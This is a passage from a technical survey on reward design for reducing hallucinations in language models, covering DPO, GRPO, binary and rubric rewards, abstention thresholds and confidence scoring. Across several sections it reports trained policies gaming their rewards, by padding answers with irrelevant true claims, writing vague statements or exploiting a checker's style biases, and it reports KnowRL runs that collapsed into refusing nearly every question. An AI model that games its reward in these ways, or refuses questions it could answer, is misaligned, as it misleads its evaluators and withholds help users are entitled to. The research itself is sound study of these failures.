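| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues found for helpfulness pairs. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on the held-out prompts for every model, although Gemma 2 2B still ended up worse than it started. Both changes contributed. For Qwen2 7B, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, subtracting λ alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.2%.

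The large gains did not appear on AlpacaEval, where no model's score changed by more than 2 points and three fell slightly. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%.

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Its scores matched human judgments fairly well on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they reflect more than truth. When a prompt asked for help in breaking an agency's encryption, an answer that complied scored 1 for factuality and a refusal scored 9. Chaduvula and colleagues also didn't compare their pairs with pairs sampled from each model, so their results can't show whether unfamiliar facts in the borrowed answers did any harm.

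### Offline training after 2024

A fixed set of answers sampled from the starting model goes out of date during training, because as the model changes, the set no longer contains the mistakes it now makes. Online training samples and scores new answers throughout. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that it has become the standard way to train reasoning models, and they use DPO only as a baseline. Offline training, which uses a fixed set, still works better in some settings. In *CroCo* (2026), it did better than online DPO on Danish-language tasks, apparently because the online version exploited biases in the reward model.

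## Online reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

Online training scores new answers after every update, so it has thousands of chances to reinforce answers that score well without being any better. Much of the research on online training is therefore about designing a reward that is hard to exploit.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Factual precision of 0.6 is poor for an easy question and good for a hard one, so a training algorithm needs something to compare it with. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics, has the policy answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group's average. The difference is the answer's *advantage*:

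Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N

Suppose the policy writes four short biographies of Yo-Yo Ma, and the reward is factual precision.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Effect on the answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | More probable |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | None |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Less probable |

The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the sum, over all tokens in all four answers, of

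min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

minus a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

- A is the advantage of the answer that contains the token.
- ρ is the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token from answer 1 more than 20% likelier earns nothing extra, which prevents one batch from changing the policy too much.

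The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages become +1.4 and −1.4. But rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 would give the same advantages, although a difference of 0.01 between two biographies is probably noise in the checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues leave out the division. They also update the weights only once per batch, so ρ is 1 during the update and the clipping has no effect.

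If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the question affects the weights only through the KL penalty.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answers, and ran the checker only on the answer. Across six sets of questions that call for long answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. The researchers suspect this is because developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code.

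A reward for the number of correct claims discourages the short, safe answers that a reward for precision alone encourages, but a policy can still earn it with claims that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law in general.

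Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

- F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, so the first term is factual precision. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims.
- log(1 + F) rewards detail. The logarithm makes the tenth supported claim worth more than the fiftieth.
- W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's own answer to the question, and 0 otherwise.
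- λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format gets −1.

The weights can determine whether padding an answer raises its reward. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the starting model's answer. The policy could add 15 true but irrelevant claims and lose the judge's preference. With μ at 0.1, this lowers the reward from 0.87 to 0.84 if λ is 0.01, but raises it from 1.18 to 1.19 if λ is 0.1. The padding adds to the reward mainly through the precision term, because extra true claims reduce the share of claims that are false.

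The researchers first tried using a language model to pick fact-seeking questions out of real chat logs, but it let through many poor ones. They then had Llama 4 write about 7,000 questions modelled on real user prompts and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. They used 4,000 of these for reinforcement learning, with four answers to each question. This run used 32 graphics processors to train the policy, 8 to generate answers and 32 to run the checker, while their DPO run used 16.

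The table shows averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
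| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. It looked best on factuality scores alone, beating the starting model by almost 30 points and stating 63% more supported claims. The researchers read its answers and found that it had achieved these gains partly by adding general, correct statements that had little to do with the question.

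The 68.1% model, which the researchers present as their main result, was trained with no weight on detail. Both it and the policy trained on precision alone stated more supported claims than the starting model, so the feared shortening didn't happen. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because with it an answer containing a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with ten correct claims out of ten scores 0.91.

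Online training accounts for only part of the difference in win rate between the online policy and DPO. DPO on the same questions reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the online policy. The researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision, with no relevance term, so the fairer comparison is with the policy trained online for precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Most of the remaining rise to 54.4% comes from the relevance term, and the researchers did not try adding a similar term to DPO.

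Results also varied a lot across the test sets, which the averages don't show. On LongFact, GPT-4o chose the main model's answers over the starting model's 65% of the time, but on two of the other sets it chose each about equally often, and on one it chose the starting model's slightly more often. Precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported. No people checked the answers, and the final scores come from the original version of the same checker that supplied the reward, so an independent checker needs to confirm them.

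### One reward for an error-free answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues used two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, to compare their whole-answer reward with other rewards and with offline training. Their reward is 1 only if the retrieved pages contradict nothing in the answer. The hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims not rated as supported by FActScore, averaged over biographies and over questions about people, places and other things, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness as a length-corrected win rate.

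| Training | Hallucination rate, 8B | Hallucination rate, 4B | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 66.2% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with high VeriScores | 60.9% | 63.8% | 55.7% |
| DPO on answers ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 58.7% | 53.0% |
| Online, general quality judge | 65.4% | 68.1% | 55.0% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 46.9% | 42.2% |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 37.7% | 53.9% |

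Using a general quality judge's scores as the reward made hallucinations worse, as training on helpfulness pairs did for Lin and colleagues. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

The VeriScore reward reduced hallucinations in the 8B model about as much as the binary reward did, but it made the model much less helpful. The policy trained with VeriScore learned to write vague, trivially true statements, while the binary-reward policy gave specific, structured advice. A claim such as "regular exercise has many health benefits" is easy to confirm, so it scores well under a reward that counts supported claims. The VeriScore policy also added correct but irrelevant information, as in the Wildes example. The researchers stopped this run after 1,000 steps, about half as many as the binary run, because more training would have further lowered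 its scores on other tasks.

On the 8B model, the binary reward's advantage over VeriScore in hallucination rate comes almost entirely from biographies, where the rate was 45.8% with the binary reward and 51.7% with VeriScore. On the other questions, the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%. The difference in helpfulness is therefore the stronger argument for the binary reward.

Training with the binary reward cut the number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6). If the policy had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained, so it could evidently distinguish doubtful claims to some extent. But it didn't learn any new facts about the people it described, and its shorter biographies wouldn't suit a reader who wanted a longer one.

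The policy apparently didn't exploit the contradiction check by inventing details that no page mentions, at least in biographies. FActScore counts such details as unsupported, and unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography.

### Why a binary reward changes less

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that their reward makes answers with errors less probable while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. This follows from the formula for the best policy π* under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model π₀ by exp(r/β) and then rescales. With a binary reward, that factor is exp(1/β) for every error-free answer and 1 for every answer with an error. For any two error-free answers a and b, the factor cancels:

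π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x)

If the starting model was three times as likely to give one error-free answer as another, the trained policy still is. Among error-free answers, the reward does not push the policy away from the style, length or structure that the starting model tended to produce.

If q is the share of answers with an error before training, the share afterwards is

q / (q + (1 − q) · exp(1/β))

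With q at 60% and β at 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39 and the result is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 7.39), or about 17%.

The average length of answers can still change, because short answers are more likely to be free of errors. Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers are detailed and 70% of those contain an error, while the other 20% are short and 20% of those contain one. Then 60% of all answers again contain an error.

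| Kind of answer | Before training | After training (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, error-free | 24% | 50% |
| Short, error-free | 16% | 33% |
| Detailed, with an error | 56% | 16% |
| Short, with an error | 4% | 1% |

Among the error-free answers, detailed ones still outnumber short ones by three to two. But short answers now make up 34% of all answers, up from 20%. A smaller β would raise that share to at most 40%.

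A graded reward has no such limit. Two error-free answers can score 1.0 and 0.7 if the search finds nothing about some of the second answer's details. With β at 0.5, training then multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by exp(0.3/0.5), or about 1.8. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 20. The policy therefore moves towards claims that are easy to confirm.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. The 2025 experiments used a β of 0.003, at which the formula would leave practically no errors. A β of 0.001 proved too small. The policy then wrote very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. The formula doesn't predict this, because it caps the share of short answers however small β is. But the reward is the same for all error-free answers, and only the KL penalty preserves their relative proportions. When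 that penalty is weak, a policy that answers everything briefly gets nearly the full reward, and answering briefly is probably easier to learn than judging each claim separately.

The researchers also tried three rewards that lie between VeriScore and their own:

- Paying 1 if an answer's VeriScore is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise made the policy less helpful, because the score still depended on style.
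- Paying for the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict led the policy to add correct statements of little relevance.
- Asking the contradiction checker for a rating from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the checker's taste for certain styles.

So neither the binary form nor the focus on contradictions was enough without the other.

A binary reward also wastes some questions, because the advantages are zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. These experiments used groups of eight answers. If 40% of the answers to a question are error-free, 98% of groups will have mixed rewards, but this falls to 34% if only 5% are error-free. This shortage of mixed rewards is also why the researchers didn't use their reward to rank answers for DPO.

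On short questions, the binary reward is 1 for either a correct answer or "I don't know", and the policy learned to abstain.

### Paying for what an answer should cover

All the rewards so far measure how much an answer says or how good it looks to a judge, without specifying what it should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a *rubric*, a checklist of the information that a useful answer would cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list, using a reference document if there is one, and a third model merges the two lists into at most 25 points. Some points are required and the rest are optional.

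An answer's coverage C is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. Once it covers all of them, it gains up to 0.2 more for optional points. With ten required and five optional points, an answer that covers eight required points and all five optional ones scores 0.64. An answer that covers all ten required points and two optional ones scores 0.88.

They combine coverage with a strict check called grounding. G is 1 if a language model judges every factual sentence in the answer to be supported, and 0 if it finds a single one that isn't. The judge goes by the supplied document when the question comes with one, so G measures faithfulness on those questions and something closer to factuality on the rest. The mixed reward is

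R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document attached, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. They tested it on four sets of factual questions, two of them with documents, as well as on CL-bench and creative writing. CL-bench tests whether a model can follow material given in the prompt and scores it by checklist. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's texts with those of a fixed model.

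| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
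| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, partly because the policy left things out. A policy can raise its coverage score by mentioning everything that might be on the checklist, true or not. When coverage was the only reward, answers more than doubled in length and fewer than one in ten was fully grounded.

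The mixed reward still puts grounding ahead of coverage. An answer with an unsupported sentence can score at most 0.5, and a fully grounded answer scores at least 0.5 even if it covers none of the required points. Adding coverage to the reward gives the policy a reason to include useful sentences that carry a small risk of being unsupported. A sentence that covers one of ten required points adds 0.032, so including it raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a fully grounded answer by less than 6.4 percentage points. With a reward for grounding alone, any such risk would lower the expected reward.

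Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Rewarding grounding alone raised the share of fully grounded answers from 0.206 to 0.512 but cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. The mixed reward raised both, grounding to 0.382 and coverage to 0.461. In early runs that rewarded grounding alone, the model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. The paper's text and results table differ on how far this model's scores on other tasks fell, so only the direction of that change is reliable.

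About 70% of the overall drop in coverage on Qwen3-4B comes from one of the four test sets, biographies written without documents, where coverage fell from 0.39 to 0.04. But coverage on that set fell to about 0.05 even for the policy trained on coverage alone. The reward doesn't easily explain that, and the researchers may have tested the untrained model differently. On the other three sets together, training on grounding alone lowered coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43, and the mixed reward raised it to 0.65. The clearest case of the policy saying less is FACTS Grounding, where every question comes with a document. Fully grounded answers rose there from 44% to 81%, while coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43 and the number of factual sentences halved.

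The study shows little about closed-book answers. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies without documents after training, almost none were fully grounded, whichever reward it had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited knowledge, which their training didn't change.

Language models wrote the rubrics for both training and testing, so a policy trained on rubrics has a built-in advantage in coverage and, to some extent, on CL-bench. Creative writing is a fairer test of transfer, though the judge may have scored longer texts higher just for their length. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a related idea to answers written with retrieved documents. It rewards small pieces of information that are checked across several sources, and reports higher factual recall on LongFact.

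### Do all-or-nothing rewards harm other tasks?

Wang and colleagues conclude that strict grounding rewards make models worse at other tasks. The model they trained with only a grounding reward lost almost half of its win rate in creative writing and more than a quarter of its CL-bench score. Chen, Asai and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward, but found almost no damage. Across ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.6 before training and 62.2 after.

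The choice of model can't explain this, because both groups trained Qwen3-4B. With the binary reward, that model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 41.7% to 43.0%, and its average on the ten tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Correcting for length doesn't explain it either. Without that correction, the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after.

The most important difference is probably that the grounding reward fails an answer for a single unsupported sentence, while the binary reward fails it only for a contradiction. In Song and colleagues' test, search results contradicted 2.8% of claims and failed to support about 45%. If each claim passed or failed independently at those rates, an answer with ten claims would pass a contradiction check about 75% of the time, but would pass a check that requires support for every claim only about one time in 400. The grounding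 judge was often given the right document, so its real failure rate was much lower. Still, each added sentence carries more risk under the grounding reward, and the obvious way to reduce that risk is to say less.

The KL penalty may matter as much. It preserves the relative proportions of error-free answers, and a small reduction in it made the policy trained with the binary reward terse. Wang and colleagues list no KL penalty among their shared training settings. If they used none or a very weak one, little kept their grounding-only policy from drifting towards short answers on every kind of prompt.

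Half of their training prompts also came with a document, and a policy that has learned to add nothing to its document might well write duller fiction. The training questions for the binary reward came from real chats, filtered for factual content. The groups also measured different things. The binary study tested open-ended chat with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which cover general requests, so a loss confined to creative writing could have gone unnoticed.

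Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one setting at a time. Training Qwen3-4B with the grounding reward and a β of 0.003 would be a first test that takes little compute. Until then, a developer who uses an all-or-nothing reward has reason to penalize only contradictions, keep a non-negligible KL penalty, and test the policy on tasks unrelated to factuality.

### Credit for individual tokens

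GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a biography of Yo-Yo Ma has four correct claims and a wrong birth year but scores above the group's average, the update makes the wrong year more probable along with everything else. Over many answers these errors tend to cancel out, because biographies with the right year score higher on average, but they make learning slower and noisier. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem in 2023 by rewarding each sentence separately.

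Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, go down to the tokens that state a particular claim. GPT-4o splits the policy's reasoning into atomic claims and records which tokens each one came from. A small checker then gives each claim a score r from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). The tokens that state the claim get the advantage

(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

where A is the advantage of the whole answer and w, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how far to trust the checker. To get w, the method removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence, so w is low.

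Suppose an answer has an advantage of +0.2 and contains a claim with r = −0.9. If w is 0.7, the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.07 and become less probable, while the rest of the answer becomes more probable. If w is 0.3, the claim's tokens get +0.09, so the negative r only weakens the update. During training, about 11% of the text spans that stated a claim had the sign of their advantage reversed.

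On Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, the method averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests, compared with 23.2 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Spreading the credit over whole sentences instead of specific tokens lowered the average to 24.4, and so did trusting every verdict fully. These gains are modest. Xie and colleagues applied the credit to the reasoning, not the final answer, and tested the method on short questions, so its effect on a long biography is unknown.

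## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

A short factual question usually calls for a single claim, so a policy can't avoid an error by leaving out a doubtful detail. It has to get the claim right or *abstain*, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether training teaches it to abstain depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

### Why accuracy-only grading favours guessing

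Under accuracy-only grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. If two models know the same facts but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score.

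"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

When the reward treats abstentions like errors, reinforcement learning teaches models to guess. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the model soon almost entirely stopped abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar side effect, in which models trained to reason became less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

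### The answering threshold

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, and the policy's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only if

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. More generally, if the reward is r for a correct answer and a for abstaining, and the penalty for a wrong answer is c, the probability p that the answer is right must satisfy p > (a + c)/(r + c). The table applies this threshold to five reward schemes. KnowRL is a method for training reasoning models on short questions.

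| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| KnowRL with abstentions penalized | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Abstaining earns as much as a correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never) |

The rule also applies to long answers, where a model abstains by leaving out a claim. The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' scoring of facts is one example.

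Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, with an instruction to answer only if more than t confident and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (Their preprint gives 2 for the middle one, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake would do, but that differs between users and applications. When the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust its behaviour and do best under every penalty, whereas without it the best model may be more or less cautious depending on the penalty. Kalai and colleagues designed this for benchmarks, but developers could also vary the stated threshold during training.

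Grading errors shift the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match test can reject a valid alternative answer that is missing from the answer key. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers this way, the true p must exceed 74% under KnowRL's scheme, instead of 67%, for answering to earn more expected reward than abstaining. If it rejects a third of them, answering never earns more than abstaining.

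### How GRPO learns when to abstain

GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer.

| Reward scheme | Abstention: reward / advantage | Wrong answer: reward / advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for anything but a correct answer | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| 0 for abstaining, −1 for an error | 0 / +0.5 | −1 / −0.5 |

If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, a group containing only these also averages −1, so neither has an advantage and the update can't favour abstaining. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions score below average and the update makes them less probable. Training therefore discourages abstaining in some groups and never directly encourages it, which explains why the policy stopped abstaining.

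With the three-valued, or *ternary*, reward of +1, 0 and −1, the group itself gives an estimate of p. If R of N answers are right and W are wrong, the average reward is (R − W)/N, so the advantage of an abstention is

0 − (R − W)/N = (W − R)/N

An abstention's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the threshold of one half. In a group of eight with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.375. If four answers are right and one is wrong, the advantage is −0.375.

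Wei and colleagues observed that, during training, abstentions became more common in groups that otherwise contained only errors and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. On one benchmark with retrieval, the ternary reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%.

They also tried labeling the questions the policy couldn't answer. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled it unknown if none was right. Only an abstention earned +1 on those questions. Adding this rule to the ternary reward slightly lowered their overall score (right answers minus wrong ones), probably because the labels were fixed while the policy's ability to answer changed. Sampling a new group of answers at each step gives a rougher estimate of that ability but keeps it current.

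### When abstaining earns as much as a correct answer

The binary reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues is 1 for both a correct short answer and "I don't know", so it does not favour answering over abstaining. In theory, the KL penalty keeps the ratio of correct answers to abstentions the same as in the starting model. The table shows two examples with β at 0.5.

| Question | Right: before / after | Wrong: before / after | "I don't know": before / after |
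|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30% / 69% | 65% / 20% | 5% / 11% |
| Obscure | 1% / 5% | 94% / 68% | 5% / 27% |

The ideal policy still gives six right answers for every abstention on the familiar question, but abstains five times for every right answer on the obscure one.

A real policy often can't tell before answering whether it will be right, but it can always get the full reward by abstaining. The KL penalty does little to prevent this when β is 0.003, as in those experiments. If the starting model abstains on a question 5% of the time, abstaining every time incurs a penalty of only 0.003 × log 20, or about 0.009. Even after that penalty, abstaining has a higher expected reward than an answer with a 98% chance of being right.

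Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy didn't go that far. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of 100 questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong. A model that attempted all 100 at the original accuracy would get 22 right and 78 wrong, so training lost at most about four right answers and avoided at most about 51 wrong ones.

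The policy may have kept answering partly because, when a group contains only right answers and abstentions, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. The pressure to abstain comes only from questions the policy sometimes gets wrong, but it can spread to other questions through the shared weights. Developers who use such a reward therefore need to check how often the policy abstains on questions it used to answer correctly.

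### KnowRL and its collapse into refusals

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) added two terms to the +2, +1 and −1. One gives +1 for the required format and −1 otherwise. The other is the share of atomic facts in the model's reasoning that GPT-4o-mini judges to be supported by retrieved text. They trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers. The table shows how the reward affected a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

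| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format and supported facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and correctness, with +1 for refusing | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, with −1 for refusing | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

KnowRL turned about a quarter of the wrong answers into refusals, but the model still got only five of the 300 questions right. The reward for refusing accounts for nearly all of this change. Checking the reasoning added little on this test, and on a Chinese version the model's error rate was lower without the check (41.0%) than with it (58.3%).

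When a refusal was penalized as much as an error, the refusal rate rose at first, but later in training the policy went back to guessing. This is expected with a threshold of zero, because a guess can't score worse than a refusal and might be right.

Even with the full reward, the model refused far less often than the threshold implies. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 67%, but the model attempted 59% of the questions and got 97% of those wrong.

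*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training five times and found the opposite problem in four of the runs, where the model ended up refusing almost everything. The runs differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and in whether they began with a *cold start*, a round of fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning. KnowRL's released code also uses a learning rate ten times higher than the one in its paper and trains fewer weights.

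| Settings | Refusals, first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's settings, cold start | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Paper's settings, no cold start | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Same, with a bug in the fact reward fixed | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Released settings, no cold start | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Released settings, cold start | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The bug removed the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the fact checker found only 5.3 facts per response instead of 11.8. Fixing the bug didn't prevent the collapse.

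The threshold helps explain why the policy collapsed. If a policy can't yet tell which of its answers are right, and fewer than two thirds of them are, it gets more reward by refusing every question than by answering every question. Refusing everything is also much easier to learn than which questions it can answer correctly. With large updates, the policy can learn to refuse everything first. Every group then contains only refusals, so the correctness reward no longer pushes the policy to answer.

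The stable run didn't learn when to refuse either. It answered almost every question and averaged a reward of −0.64, although refusing every question in the right format would have scored +2. The cold start probably caused this, since it cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a sample of 300 questions. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a policy that refuses 0.2% of the time produces a refusal in fewer than 2% of groups of eight answers.

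The same study also retrained FAITH, a method that estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes the estimate into the prompt and rewards appropriate refusals. The retrained model almost never refused, although the estimates marked 17–56% of questions as unknown. It had first been fine-tuned on short, correct answers, so it probably produced few refusals that could be rewarded. Before reinforcement learning, developers should therefore check that the model sometimes abstains and sometimes answers correctly, ideally on the same questions.

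Ren and colleagues' released model is closer to the collapsed runs. It refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Right answers fell from nine to two, and wrong ones from 440 to 33.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A threshold forces a choice between answering and abstaining. Alternatively, developers can have the policy state its confidence along with its answer, and let whoever uses the model decide how much is enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models this way with a method called RLCR, which combines the score for correctness with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

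reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

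The derivative of the average reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the policy maximizes it by stating q = p. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the policy earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scores that reward honest confidence can also reward deliberately wrong answers. The logarithmic score adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. The best report is still q = p, but the penalty for being unsure can exceed the reward for being right. When p is 30%, the best average reward is about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier score, the average reward at q = p never falls below zero, so a deliberately wrong answer can't earn more.

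If a model states its confidence, an application can set its own threshold for showing answers without retraining the model. A medical service could hide answers below 95%, while a quiz game could show them all. But the reward only encourages the model to match its confidence to its accuracy on the training questions, so the model may be badly calibrated on other subjects. Percentages can also be awkward in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. In a long answer, a single percentage can't show which claims are doubtful, and one for every claim would be tedious to read. Leaving out doubtful claims may serve readers better.

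### Over-refusal and fewer errors

Over-refusal means abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues measured how over-refusal changes with the reward for abstaining in Llama 3.1 8B, which answered using retrieved documents. They kept the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
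|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

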